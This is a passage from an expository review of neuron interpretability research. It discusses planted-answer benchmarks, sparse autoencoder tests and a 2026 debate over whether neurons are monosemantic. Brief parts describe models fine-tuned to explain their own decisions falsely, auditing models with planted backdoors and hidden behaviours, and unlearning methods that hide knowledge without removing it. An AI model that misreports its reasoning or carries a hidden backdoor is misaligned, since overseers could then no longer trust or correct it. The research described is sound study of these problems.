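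The superposition is also in the wrong place for testing neuron labels. Compression affects the residual stream but doesn't change the MLP weights, so each neuron still computes roughly what the compiler assigned to it. Lindner and colleagues call tests on compiled models a "minimum bar".

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) wanted more realistic networks, so they trained 86 small transformers to follow known programs, 85 of them from Tracr. During training, they repeatedly replaced one component's activations with those from a different input. The network's output had to change exactly as the program's would if the matching variable changed. If the component had no role in the program, replacing its activations had to leave the output unchanged. The 16 main models passed both checks on all the validation data.

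Their weights look much more like those of ordinary networks than Tracr's do. But the known answer covers only whole attention heads and MLP layers, not single neurons. Gupta and colleagues also point out that each model performs only one task, which gives it too few features to show superposition, and that their benchmark is unsuitable for testing natural-language descriptions.

### Known features without a network

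Superposition is easier to plant without a network. Researchers can choose thousands of random directions, add up a few at a time, and train an SAE on the sums. A good SAE should find the original directions.

Korznikov and colleagues built superposition into a test with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four types of SAE the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active features, which nobody knows for a real model. The table shows the share of features that each SAE recovered. A feature counts as recovered if one of the SAE's directions closely matches the feature's true direction.

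| Type of SAE | All features equally common | Very unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 features) | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

TopK allows a fixed number of active features on every input, while BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. Korznikov and colleagues think the stricter limit leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. The other three SAEs did find alternatives, since they explained about 67% of the variance in the equal-frequency test while recovering almost nothing.

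With unequal frequencies, all four explained about 71% of the variance and found mostly the common features. The rarest features occurred in about three of every million inputs, and the most common in 6%. With frequencies spread over that range, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, so an SAE can reconstruct much of the data from those alone. The most common 43% account for almost 99%, so learning the rest would improve even TopK's reconstruction only slightly.

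*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Each feature is active on between 0.05% and 40% of inputs, strengths vary, and some features tend to occur together. Many features form hierarchies, where, for example, "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is. The recommended SAE has 4,096 entries, because real SAEs probably also have fewer entries than the model has features.

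The best SAE had an F1 score of about 0.88 at detecting the features it had learned. Simple classifiers trained with the right answers averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contain information that the SAEs failed to extract. The SAE's score also overstates its performance, because it is averaged over the SAE's entries rather than the known features. An SAE with 4,096 entries can give at most a quarter of the features their own entries, and the rest do not lower its score. Measuring recall separately for every known feature would show which ones the SAE missed.

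Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also changed the data to see what makes recovery harder. When feature strengths varied more, every SAE's F1 score fell because weak activations became hard to distinguish from interference. Stronger correlations between features slightly lowered F1 but improved reconstruction, probably because SAEs merged features that occur together. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a theoretical analysis, predicts a related failure in which the SAE shrinks the activations of heavily overlapping features, sometimes to zero.

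A different type of SAE did best in each test. Matryoshka was the best type in SynthSAEBench, but in the other test it was one of the three that recovered less than a tenth of the features. Plain TopK did best in that test, but SynthSAEBench did not include it. A ranking from one set of synthetic data may therefore not hold for another, let alone for a language model.

Neither test can evaluate labels, because feature 1,347 is just a random direction that no text activates. For this reason, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) had to leave automated labelling out of the synthetic part of its audit. The audit did include combined targets, such as "feature 12 and feature 123, or feature 1,037", to imitate concepts that a model stores in several pieces. Researchers can test whether an SAE's features detect such a combination, but an agent has no text to read or type.

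### Known rules in a language model

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted known answers in a real language model. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, based on ten fields such as colour and horsepower. Each copy learned its own decision tree, using one to four of the fields. A third of the copies also learned to explain their decisions truthfully, a third learned to cite irrelevant fields, and the rest were not trained to explain their decisions.

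To test an interpretability tool, the researchers gave GPT-5.1 ten inputs, along with the model's decisions and the tool's output on them. GPT-5.1 proposed a rule, which GPT-4.1 applied to 90 other inputs. The black-box baseline used only the ten inputs and decisions. The table gives the percentage of decisions predicted correctly, with margins of about two points.

| Extra information | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
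|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Gradients and RelP were the only internal tools that consistently beat the baseline, gradients by about three points and RelP by about four to six. Gradients estimate how much a small change to each field would affect the decision, and RelP is a related method. The logit lens, which translates a layer's activations directly into predicted tokens, made no clear difference. Asking the model worked best, but only when it had learned to answer truthfully.

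Zhong and colleagues then examined how much importance each tool gave to each field. Whether a field belonged to the rule explained 56% of the variation in RelP's scores, but less than 3% of the variation in scores from the SAE methods and the logit lens. Those tools' scores mostly reflected what the input was about and hardly reflected how the model used it. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope and weren't trained further on the altered models, so they may have lacked features for the new rules.

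Pando has known answers for a model's behaviour, including which fields matter, but not for its neurons. Zhong and colleagues do not claim that a model stores its rule as a tree, and the rule could be spread over hundreds of neurons. If an agent labelled one of these neurons "cars with high horsepower", Pando would have no known answer to check the label against.

### A network with cleaner neurons

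Researchers can also change the network so that its own neurons provide the known answers. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer language model on short children's stories. In each MLP layer, only the eight most active of the 8,192 neurons keep their activations for any token and the rest become zero, so neurons have to specialise.

GPT-4o mini described 100 random neurons from their top-activating examples, then used each description to sort 20 new passages into active and inactive ones.

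| Model | Neurons per layer | Labelling score |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 0.866 |
| Dense model of the same width | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Dense model with the same loss | 1,024 | 0.605 |

The Sparse Transformer's score is 43% higher than that of the dense model with equal loss. This percentage understates the difference because guessing would score 0.5. The sparse model beats chance by 0.366, more than three times the dense model's margin of 0.105. The dense model of the same width did only slightly better than the narrow one, so most of the gain comes from sparsity.

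The test favours strong activations, so it could miss weak second meanings. But the researchers also inspected 20 neurons at several levels of activation and found one specific concept for each, such as planning verbs, loud noises, or the moral at the end of a story. The model seems to rely on neurons of this kind. For 14 of 15 prompts, 50 or fewer were enough to preserve at least 95% of the expected next word's probability, and the median number needed was 12.

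Their meanings are still less certain than those of planted functions, because researchers inferred the Sparse Transformer's labels by studying the model, and those labels misclassified 13% of the test passages.

Researchers do know exactly which neurons are active and what each adds to the layer's output. Korznikov and colleagues used this to test an SAE, giving it the correct dictionary size and number of active features. The directions it learned had an average cosine similarity of only 0.465 with the closest true ones, while a transcoder of the same size reached 0.709. The SAE did poorly even though the layer's output is exactly the kind of sparse sum that SAEs are designed to decompose.

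In another experiment, they trained an ordinary dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers, which had 8,192. Having fewer neurons forced the dense layer to mix concepts within each one. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of a typical dense neuron's associations. One dense neuron combined parts that respond to "own", "they", "together" and "upon", and each part promotes different next words.

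The figure of 150 may overstate the number of meanings, because eight sparse neurons are active on each token and a response caused by one also counts towards the other seven. Even so, this dense layer is the closest existing match for a fair test. It has more known features than neurons, training determined how strong and common those features are, and an agent could test it with ordinary sentences. However, Korznikov and colleagues did not test an agent on the dense neurons.

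| Construction | More known features than units? | Unequal strengths and frequencies? | Ordinary text as input? | Known answer for each unit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed Tracr | Yes, in the residual stream | Not controlled | No | Compression can change it |
| InterpBench | No | Not controlled | Mostly no | Only for whole components |
| Synthetic features | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, but without names |
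| Pando | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | No |
| Sparse Transformer | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the labels are right |
| Its dense imitation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Approximately |

### Joining units with known meanings

A simpler way to make a mixed unit is to add the activations of several clean ones. The closest published example is in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025). In that study, people saw a grid of images from either one clean vision neuron or two, and said how many themes they saw. The researchers used the answers only to filter out careless participants. There seems to be no published test that scores labels or agents on units mixed this way.

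The Sparse Transformer would make such a test fairly easy to build. Take its neurons for planning verbs, loud noises and story morals, scale each one so that its highest activation is 1, and call the results a₁, a₂ and a₃. The joined unit is

u = 10a₁ + 6a₂ + 4a₃

The weights match how strongly the hypothetical neuron responds to chess, road transport and cooking. For any text the agent types, the Sparse Transformer computes the three activations and the test returns u. The agent should also get the unit's top-activating examples, as it would for a real neuron.

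Three meanings are a better minimum for a test unit than two. Dreyer and colleagues found a vision neuron that apparently had three meanings, and splitting its images into two groups did not separate them well. The unit's activations for each meaning should also keep their natural variation. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that a concept's activations on a real neuron form a roughly bell-shaped distribution, so a unit that always returned exactly 10, 6 or 4 would make its meanings too easy to separate.

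Before the test, the agent should label each of the three neurons separately. If it fails on one, researchers should replace that neuron, because a later failure would be weak evidence about mixing. The weights should then rotate through all six orders, so that each concept is the strongest in two of them. Otherwise, an agent that has trouble with morals might seem to miss weak meanings. Some units should have only one meaning and others four or five, or an agent could do well by always listing three.

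To score a description, a judge who has only the description reads a set of passages and accepts those that fit it. The set has 20 passages for each meaning, in which only the neuron for that meaning is active, and 60 in which none of these neurons is active. Some of the 60 should be near misses, such as passages about quiet noises. The recall for a meaning is the share of its 20 passages that the judge accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share accepted of the 60. The table shows what a careful judge would do with four descriptions.

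| Description | Recall, planning | Recall, noises | Recall, morals | False alarms | Average recall minus false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning verbs | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Planning verbs or loud noises | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Things in children's stories | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All three concepts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each meaning counts equally, however rare or weak it is. Averaging recall separately for the strongest, middle and weakest meanings would show whether an agent tends to stop after the strongest. An agent that always did so would score 1 for the strongest meaning and 0 for the other two in all six orders.

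A single joined unit is polysemantic, but it doesn't amount to superposition. To create superposition, researchers could combine the 8,192 neurons of one layer into 1,024 mixed units, with each neuron contributing to three of them. A mixed unit would then have 24 meanings on average. An agent could label the mixed units directly, or label the features of an SAE trained on them. Researchers could then score both sets of labels against the same known concepts. If the SAE found a concept's direction but its label was wrong, the error would come from the labelling. In a real network, researchers can't separate labelling errors from SAE errors as cleanly.

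### Is planted superposition realistic?

This design combines features at random, whereas training determines which features share a neuron in a real network. If networks generally combine features that never occur together, like the word pairs in Gurnee and colleagues' study, random combinations will produce more interference than real ones.

Some evidence from the dense imitation of the Sparse Transformer points the other way. Sparse neurons that were often active together had more similar patterns in the dense layer than those that rarely were, with average distances of 0.29 and 0.44 respectively, where 0 means identical. But some of this similarity is automatic, because neurons active on the same tokens get their patterns partly from the same data.

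A weighted sum seems to be a reasonable first approximation of what training produces. The researchers averaged the weights of the sparse neurons associated with each dense neuron and compared the result with the dense neuron's actual weights. The cosine similarity was about 0.60, versus 0.15 when the associations were shuffled. But this dense layer only learned to copy another layer, and a model that learns to predict text from the start might mix its features differently.

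How researchers plant an answer can also affect which tools find it. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of the Pando models with the same rules but a different training method. The original versions kept only 86% of Gemma's score on a chat test and 47% on a measure of how natural their reasoning looked, and retraining restored much of both. The logit lens tended to get better at revealing a model's rule the more that model's general abilities improved. Some of the poor results in Pando may therefore be due to damaged models.

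Because of such effects, a recall of 60% on planted units would not mean that an agent finds 60% of the meanings of real neurons. Comparisons between agents are more likely to carry over, and researchers can check whether they do. Gupta and colleagues ran a similar check on 11 of their tasks. They found that a circuit-finding method behaved more like it does on ordinary networks when run on their trained models than when run on Tracr's models. To check agents, researchers could test several of them on both the joined units and the dense imitation. If the same agent scores highest on both and the same kinds of meaning are missed, random joining is probably realistic enough for choosing between agents. If not, the dense imitation is the better test, because its meanings were mixed by training.

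It is harder to decide how many meanings each unit should have. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real model has or how much they overlap, so the settings of any synthetic test are partly guesses. An agent that can handle three meanings may fail with 24 or 150, and which of these tests matters most depends on how many meanings real neurons typically have.

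## Are real neurons less mixed than was believed?

In 2026, several groups of researchers argued that real neurons are much less mixed than most of the field had assumed. If they are right, the simple planted functions in FIND and MAIA are closer to real neurons than the best-known polysemantic examples suggest. But some groups counted how many neurons a model needs for a task, some studied what activates each neuron, and others studied what each neuron adds to the model's output. The same neuron can look mixed on one of these measures but not on another.

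### Circuits made of neurons

To explain how a model produces an answer, researchers look for a circuit, a small set of units that accounts for one behaviour. They had often built circuits from SAE features because circuits of neurons seemed to need far more units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that this difference came mostly from how people had measured it. Sarah Schwettmann, who led the work on FIND, co-wrote the paper.

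Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". Some sentences put another noun in the way, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The score, m, is how much higher the model rates the right verb than the wrong one. To test a circuit, Arora and colleagues fixed every unit outside it at its average activation and measured how much of the preference remained:

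faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

Here m(all) is the score of the intact model, and m(none) is the score when every unit is fixed at its average. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. The researchers then fixed the units in the circuit and left the others alone. The same formula now gives the "completeness", which is 0 for a perfect circuit because the units outside it contribute nothing. For example, suppose m(none) is 0 and the right verb leads by 4 points in the intact model, by 3.8 with the circuit alone, and by 0.2 with everything else alone. The faithfulness is 0.95 and the completeness is 0.05.

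Earlier comparisons had used the MLP block's outputs, which add its neurons' contributions together and so don't correspond to single neurons. Using the neurons' own activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Most of the remaining gap between neurons and SAE features was due to the method for choosing units. With RelP, which did best among the internal tools in Pando, neuron circuits needed about as few units as SAE circuits did.

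In a model with more than 450,000 neurons, about 200 then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and about 100 were enough to control the choice of verb. The number of different neurons may be even smaller, because Arora and colleagues counted a neuron separately at each position in the sentence. In another task, the model had to work out which state a city is in and then name that state's capital. Small groups of neurons represented the intermediate steps, and changing their activations changed the answer.

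A circuit can be small even if its neurons each have several meanings, because its size only measures how many neurons matter for a task. The hypothetical neuron for chess, road transport and cooking could be essential to a circuit for completing recipes and still respond to chess, and a test made of recipes would not reveal this. The study does remove one practical reason for preferring SAE features. Using neurons also leaves nothing out, whereas an SAE circuit may have to include the reconstruction error as a unit that nobody can label.

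### The cat-and-car neuron again

The broadest claim came from Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued, as a working hypothesis, that the field had misread the examples that convinced it of the standard view. Cammarata had helped establish that view by working on both *Zoom In* and OpenAI's labelling of GPT-2 XL.

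The most famous of these examples is InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron. Olah and colleagues had found no property that the cats and cars shared. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape found in both.

If this explanation is right, a neuron for V shapes should also respond to V shapes that belong to neither cats nor cars, such as an open book seen from the end, just as a neuron for sleekness should also respond to snakes and ferrets. An agent with MAIA's image generator could check this in a few minutes. If those images have no effect, the neuron may respond only to a V shape combined with other details, and the more details the explanation has to include, the closer it comes to "cats or cars" again.

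The other famous example from *Zoom In* was the car feature spread over several dog neurons. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, so the network was not storing anything there. He never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no other published one.

That objection applies to other evidence too. Gurnee and colleagues showed in 2023 that adding up the activations of three neurons picks out "social security", but the researchers did the adding themselves. To show that the model uses this sum, they would also need to find something in a later layer that depends on it. The toy models still show that training can produce superposition, so losing the car example does not prove that large networks lack it.

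The last layer of InceptionV1 had also worried researchers, because almost none of its neurons were interpretable. Cammarata blames architectural problems that overloaded the later layers, and weak tools that made those layers look even less interpretable. He trained a version with a more modern architecture but the same size and training data, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret.

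This is better evidence than reinterpreting an existing neuron, because it comes from changing the network. If having too few neurons had forced the original layer to mix unrelated concepts, the new layer should have mixed them too. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, which split into specific cars in the larger versions. Based on the toy models, unrelated concepts should have shared neurons as space ran out.

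The result may not carry over to language models, which have many more things to represent than an image classifier does. "Easy to interpret" is also a judgement, which Cammarata made about networks he had studied for months.

### How a neuron grows offshoots

Cammarata thinks most of the remaining polysemanticity comes from what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts to respond to things related to what it already detects, and then to things related to those. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Each step makes sense, but "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy", so anyone who saw only the first and last would think the neuron was mixed.

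Cammarata also retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed the least interpretable neurons he could find as they developed. They seemed to grow into neighbouring concepts in the same way.

This changes how hard the search is for an interpretability agent. After finding that a neuron responds to chess, an agent has no reason to try cooking. But from "do it yourself" it can get to "diy", and from there to other words with "iy". Testing close variations of the first success therefore works poorly for a planted "A or B" function but well for a neuron like the "diy" one, provided the agent varies spelling as well as meaning. An agent that went from "do it yourself" to "home repairs" and "carpentry" would move away from the "iy" words.

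People are good at finding connections between two things once they have seen both, which makes it hard to tell whether an offshoot is really related to a neuron's main concept. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' study, both readers found a pattern in 14% of lists of random sentences. For a blind test, researchers could take 100 neurons with a main concept and an offshoot, swap the offshoots between half of them, and ask judges who don't know about the swaps which pairs are related. If the judges accepted 90% of the real pairs and 10% of the swapped ones, the connections would be convincing. If they accepted 70% of the swapped ones, calling two responses "related" would mean very little.

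Training records provide a check that depends less on judgement. If "diy" always appears before "do it yourself" across several training runs of the same network, the second probably grew from the first. If the order is random, people may have imposed the connection afterwards.

### One main job for each pole

Cammarata's best-known figure is that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, treated as a unit of its own. To see why the sign matters, it helps to know how neurons in many current language models differ from the ReLU neurons described at the start. They compute two weighted sums of their inputs, g and u, and combine them:

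activation = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero, so the sum g acts as a gate. With g = 3, the activation is 5.7 when u = 2 and −5.7 when u = −2. With g = −3 and u = 2, the gate is nearly closed and the activation is only −0.3. Strong positive and strong negative activations push the model's output in opposite directions, so they can serve different functions.

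Cammarata estimates that another 7% or so of poles have two related jobs, and that 2–4% are not yet understood. Results were roughly similar for dense and mixture-of-experts models, and for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. By contrast, he puts the share of interpretable neurons in OpenAI's GPT-2 XL study at about 1.7% by the study's most generous measure.

A neuron with only one job at each pole can still have two jobs overall. If the 90% figure applied independently to both poles, about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole. Some of those neurons may use only one pole, and others may have two related jobs, but the rest would be polysemantic in the usual sense. An agent that looks only for what activates a neuron most, as MAIA's prompt instructs, would describe one pole and miss the other.

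The estimate comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that it depends on the layer, on what counts as one thing, and on how far down the range of activations one looks. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and one for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people associated with him. The 90% estimate counts these weaker responses as offshoots. NeuronScope found about five meanings per neuron in a Llama model, but it sometimes listed overlapping responses separately, so both counts could be right about the same neuron.

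The labelling tool wrongly marked some responses as unrelated. For example, the Titanic neuron often activates just before the word "boat", but the tool used only the preceding text to label the context, so it missed the connection. Among the groups of neurons that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures, but the samples were small and only strong activations counted. Cammarata added an overall figure because early reviewers wanted one, and advises against treating it as precise.

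### Weak activations in a model with experts

The month after the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published more systematic measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model is divided into many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

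The researchers first tested how much the weak activations matter. For each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 activations in the chosen experts of a layer and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's prediction loss rose by 2.9%, and they describe the effect on its capabilities as modest. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations in the top 3% or bottom 3% of its range of values.

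An average rise in loss can hide a large effect on a few inputs. If the average loss were 2, a rise of 2.9% would be 0.058. A rise of 0.058 on every token would hardly matter, but the average would be the same if the loss rose by 5.8 on one token in a hundred and stayed the same on the rest. On those tokens, the probability of the correct answer would fall by a factor of about 330. A rare meaning that produces weak activations could be important on those tokens.

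### Sorting inputs by circuit

Tigges and colleagues next asked how many different functions each neuron has. For each input, they traced which earlier neurons caused the neuron's activation and how that activation affected later neurons. They then grouped the inputs for which these connections were similar and called each group a mode. Golimblevskaia and colleagues had grouped inputs for transcoder features in a similar way.

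Most neurons had either a single mode or one that produced the vast majority of the neuron's effect. The others usually had a few modes that the method could describe. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

One of their examples is a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes. The label "Colorado" would predict most of what this neuron does for the model but would fail whenever the rare mode was active. It is debatable whether the neuron has two meanings, since Colorado has tornadoes.

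Grouping by effect also measures something different from what FIND tests. In a planted "A or B" function, A and B count equally, so an agent that names only one has found half of the answer. If one mode accounts for 95% of a real neuron's effect and another for 5%, an agent that names only the larger one has explained nearly everything the neuron usually contributes, even though it has missed half of the meanings.

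### What 95% accuracy leaves out

The third set of tests is the most relevant to interpretability agents, because agents experimented on the real neurons and then wrote the descriptions. Given only a description, a judge could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

Random text is an easy contrast because it rarely contains anything close to the concept. Suppose a neuron responds only to Colorado and an agent labels it "American states". A judge gets 100 passages about Colorado and 100 random ones, two of which mention another state. It accepts every passage that fits the label, including those two, so it is right on 198 of 200, or 99%. If the other 100 passages were all about Texas and Ohio, the judge would accept all 200, and the same wrong label would score 50%.

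The contrast also does little to expose missing meanings, because whether they show up depends on which activating passages the judge sees. In the three-meaning example, changing only those passages moved the score of "chess" from 100% to 53%. Paulo and colleagues, who sampled the full range of activations, got detection scores of only 0.53 to 0.59 for neurons. Better agents and cleaner neurons may explain part of the gap between those scores and 95%, but finding out how much would require running both tests on the same units.

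In another test, the researchers removed a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then put back activations that a language model had predicted from the neuron's description. In the range of strong activations, this achieved 73% of the maximum possible reduction in loss.

This measure is more demanding than detection because a description has to predict how strongly the neuron responds to each token, and mistakes count in proportion to how much they affect the model. Using a label such as "American states" would activate the neuron in the wrong places and could make the model's predictions worse. The test still provides little evidence about weak activations, where Tigges and colleagues found their descriptions less precise.

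The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text. This is good evidence that a description identifies something the neuron responds to, but not that the description is complete. MAIA wrote some of its worst labels after generating an image that activated the neuron unusually strongly.

How much we miss by focusing on strong activations depends on how we define "strong". The table uses the collection of a million passages and the neuron that activates at 10 for chess, 6 for road transport and 4 for cooking. It shows what remains of the neuron's responses under each definition.

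| Which activations count as strong | Meanings that remain |
|---|---|
| At least 75% of the maximum | Chess |
| At least 50% of the maximum | Chess and road transport |
| The top 3% of passages | Chess, road transport and cooking |

The top 3% contains 30,000 passages, far more than the 1,600 that activate this neuron, so a percentile cut-off keeps all of its activations. A neuron that responds to something on most tokens would lose many of its activations. The experiment that removed 92.2% of activations instead ranked the neurons against each other on each token. Under that method, whether the response to cooking survives depends on how many other neurons respond more strongly to the same token. Cammarata mentions the choice between percentiles and fractions of the maximum, and opposes applying one standard to every neuron.

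### The neuron that adds "John"

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic studied what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what activates it. Each neuron has a fixed list of output weights, w. Whenever it activates, it adds w, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream.

They translated w into words with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues had introduced a few months earlier in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). A Jacobian is a table of how much a small change in each number at one layer would change each number at a later layer. The J-lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts to get a single conversion from a layer's activations to the words they make the model more likely to produce.

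One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B activates in a question about a password-cracking tool and in a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The answers are John the Ripper and John, and in both cases the neuron makes "John" more likely. The neuron responds to two unrelated subjects if judged by its inputs, but it has one simple effect on the output. An existing automated description, written from the inputs that activate the neuron, doesn't mention John.

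The neuron also shows why it matters which pole is examined. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds −w. The passages with the highest activations would therefore come from the pole that has almost no effect.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This counts against the simplest picture of superposition. In the two-neuron layer from the opening section, neuron 1 adds to the readings for both feature 1 and feature 3 every time it activates, whichever is present. If real neurons worked like that, most of them should add several unrelated concepts at once.

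The result depends on what the J-lens can detect. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that some positions add very noisy data to the average, and that an improved version of the lens recovers a model's intermediate steps more reliably. The noise could hide a weak second concept or make one appear that isn't there.

The qualification "at once" matters because a neuron can still have different meanings on different inputs. It can add w on some inputs and −w on others, but never both together, and the two can promote unrelated words. A neuron can also have unrelated triggers that rarely appear together. Suppose it responds to three subjects, each independently present in one passage in a hundred. Of the passages that contain at least one of these subjects, only about 1% contain two or more. When the neuron responds, it would be responding to a single subject about 99% of the time, but its label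 would still need to name all three.

Whether this matters depends on what the label is for. Someone who wants to know why the model answered "John" needs to know the neuron's output, but to use the neuron to detect password cracking, they would need to know that it also responds to the Bible.

Shone and Dunlap looked at two other reasons for giving up on interpreting neurons. They found that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers, although researchers had thought that models represent a concept differently from layer to layer. They also confirmed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which fits Huang and colleagues' results. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be spread over many neurons and still be readable from their labels.

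### Using neurons as tools

If neurons are clean enough to label, they should also be useful without an SAE. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search pick neurons based on their top examples, descriptions and J-lens readings. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output to the residual stream changed the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

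Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that researchers had deliberately altered, for example by training in a backdoor. In a test of methods meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, neurons helped show that most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

These results show that a model has some neurons with clear, useful functions. They are weaker evidence about how mixed a typical neuron is, because the best neurons could be picked from hundreds of thousands of candidates. Even if most neurons were badly mixed, an agent might find a good detector for harmful text among the others.

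### A smaller share but a larger number

Tigges and colleagues' figures for how many activations a model needs all came from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated that part of the work on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, measuring how many neurons had to be kept on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons needed still rose in every dense family, because the larger models have so many more of them.

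| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The post and Cammarata measure different properties, although the post's title suggests a direct contradiction. A model could use 286,000 neurons on a token even if each had exactly one meaning. The rise may also partly reflect a stricter test, since larger models usually have a lower loss, which makes the 2.9% allowance smaller in absolute terms. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% figure.

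Even a perfect set of labels would leave much to explain, because nobody can read 286,000 labels for every token. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons because they left all the others at their average activations and explained a single choice between two forms of a verb, which is a far smaller task than explaining everything that affects the next word.

inneratom-ai also found that the 92.2% figure leaves out part of the Goodfire model. Each layer has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues had left it untouched. Counting its neurons, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% to stay within the same loss. The activations that matter are still a small minority, but a larger one than the original figure suggests.

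Neurons inside an expert look unusually selective, but they receive only the tokens that the router sends them. In another check, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm instead, in two mixture-of-experts models, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the text. This may not apply to the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

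For labelling, it makes little difference whether a neuron is itself selective or the router limits the text it receives. If the router never sends an expert any text about cooking, the labels for that expert's neurons don't need to cover cooking. But the result would not carry over to a dense model, in which every neuron processes every token.

### Which texts were the neurons tested on?

The pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praised the Goodfire work but questioned how far it applies beyond the texts used to test it. Researchers study a model's internals largely to predict behaviour nobody has seen yet. Descriptions that work on familiar text are of limited help with that, and they should at least predict more than a person could by reading the prompt.

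testingthewaters suggests several kinds of text for further tests: nonsense, patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, tokens that are known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts, and attempts to get round a model's safety training. All of these are rare in ordinary text. A neuron with a special role in one of them could look perfectly clean in an audit, just as unit 221 in BERT looked simple to anyone who read only questions from Quora.

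The size of the test collection doesn't remove the problem. Ten billion tokens will contain many things that a sample of a million misses, but may include very little text written to attack a model. An agent has an advantage here because it can write such text itself if told to. Until researchers run tests with such text, the 95% accuracy has been shown only for ordinary text.

### Reactions to the essay

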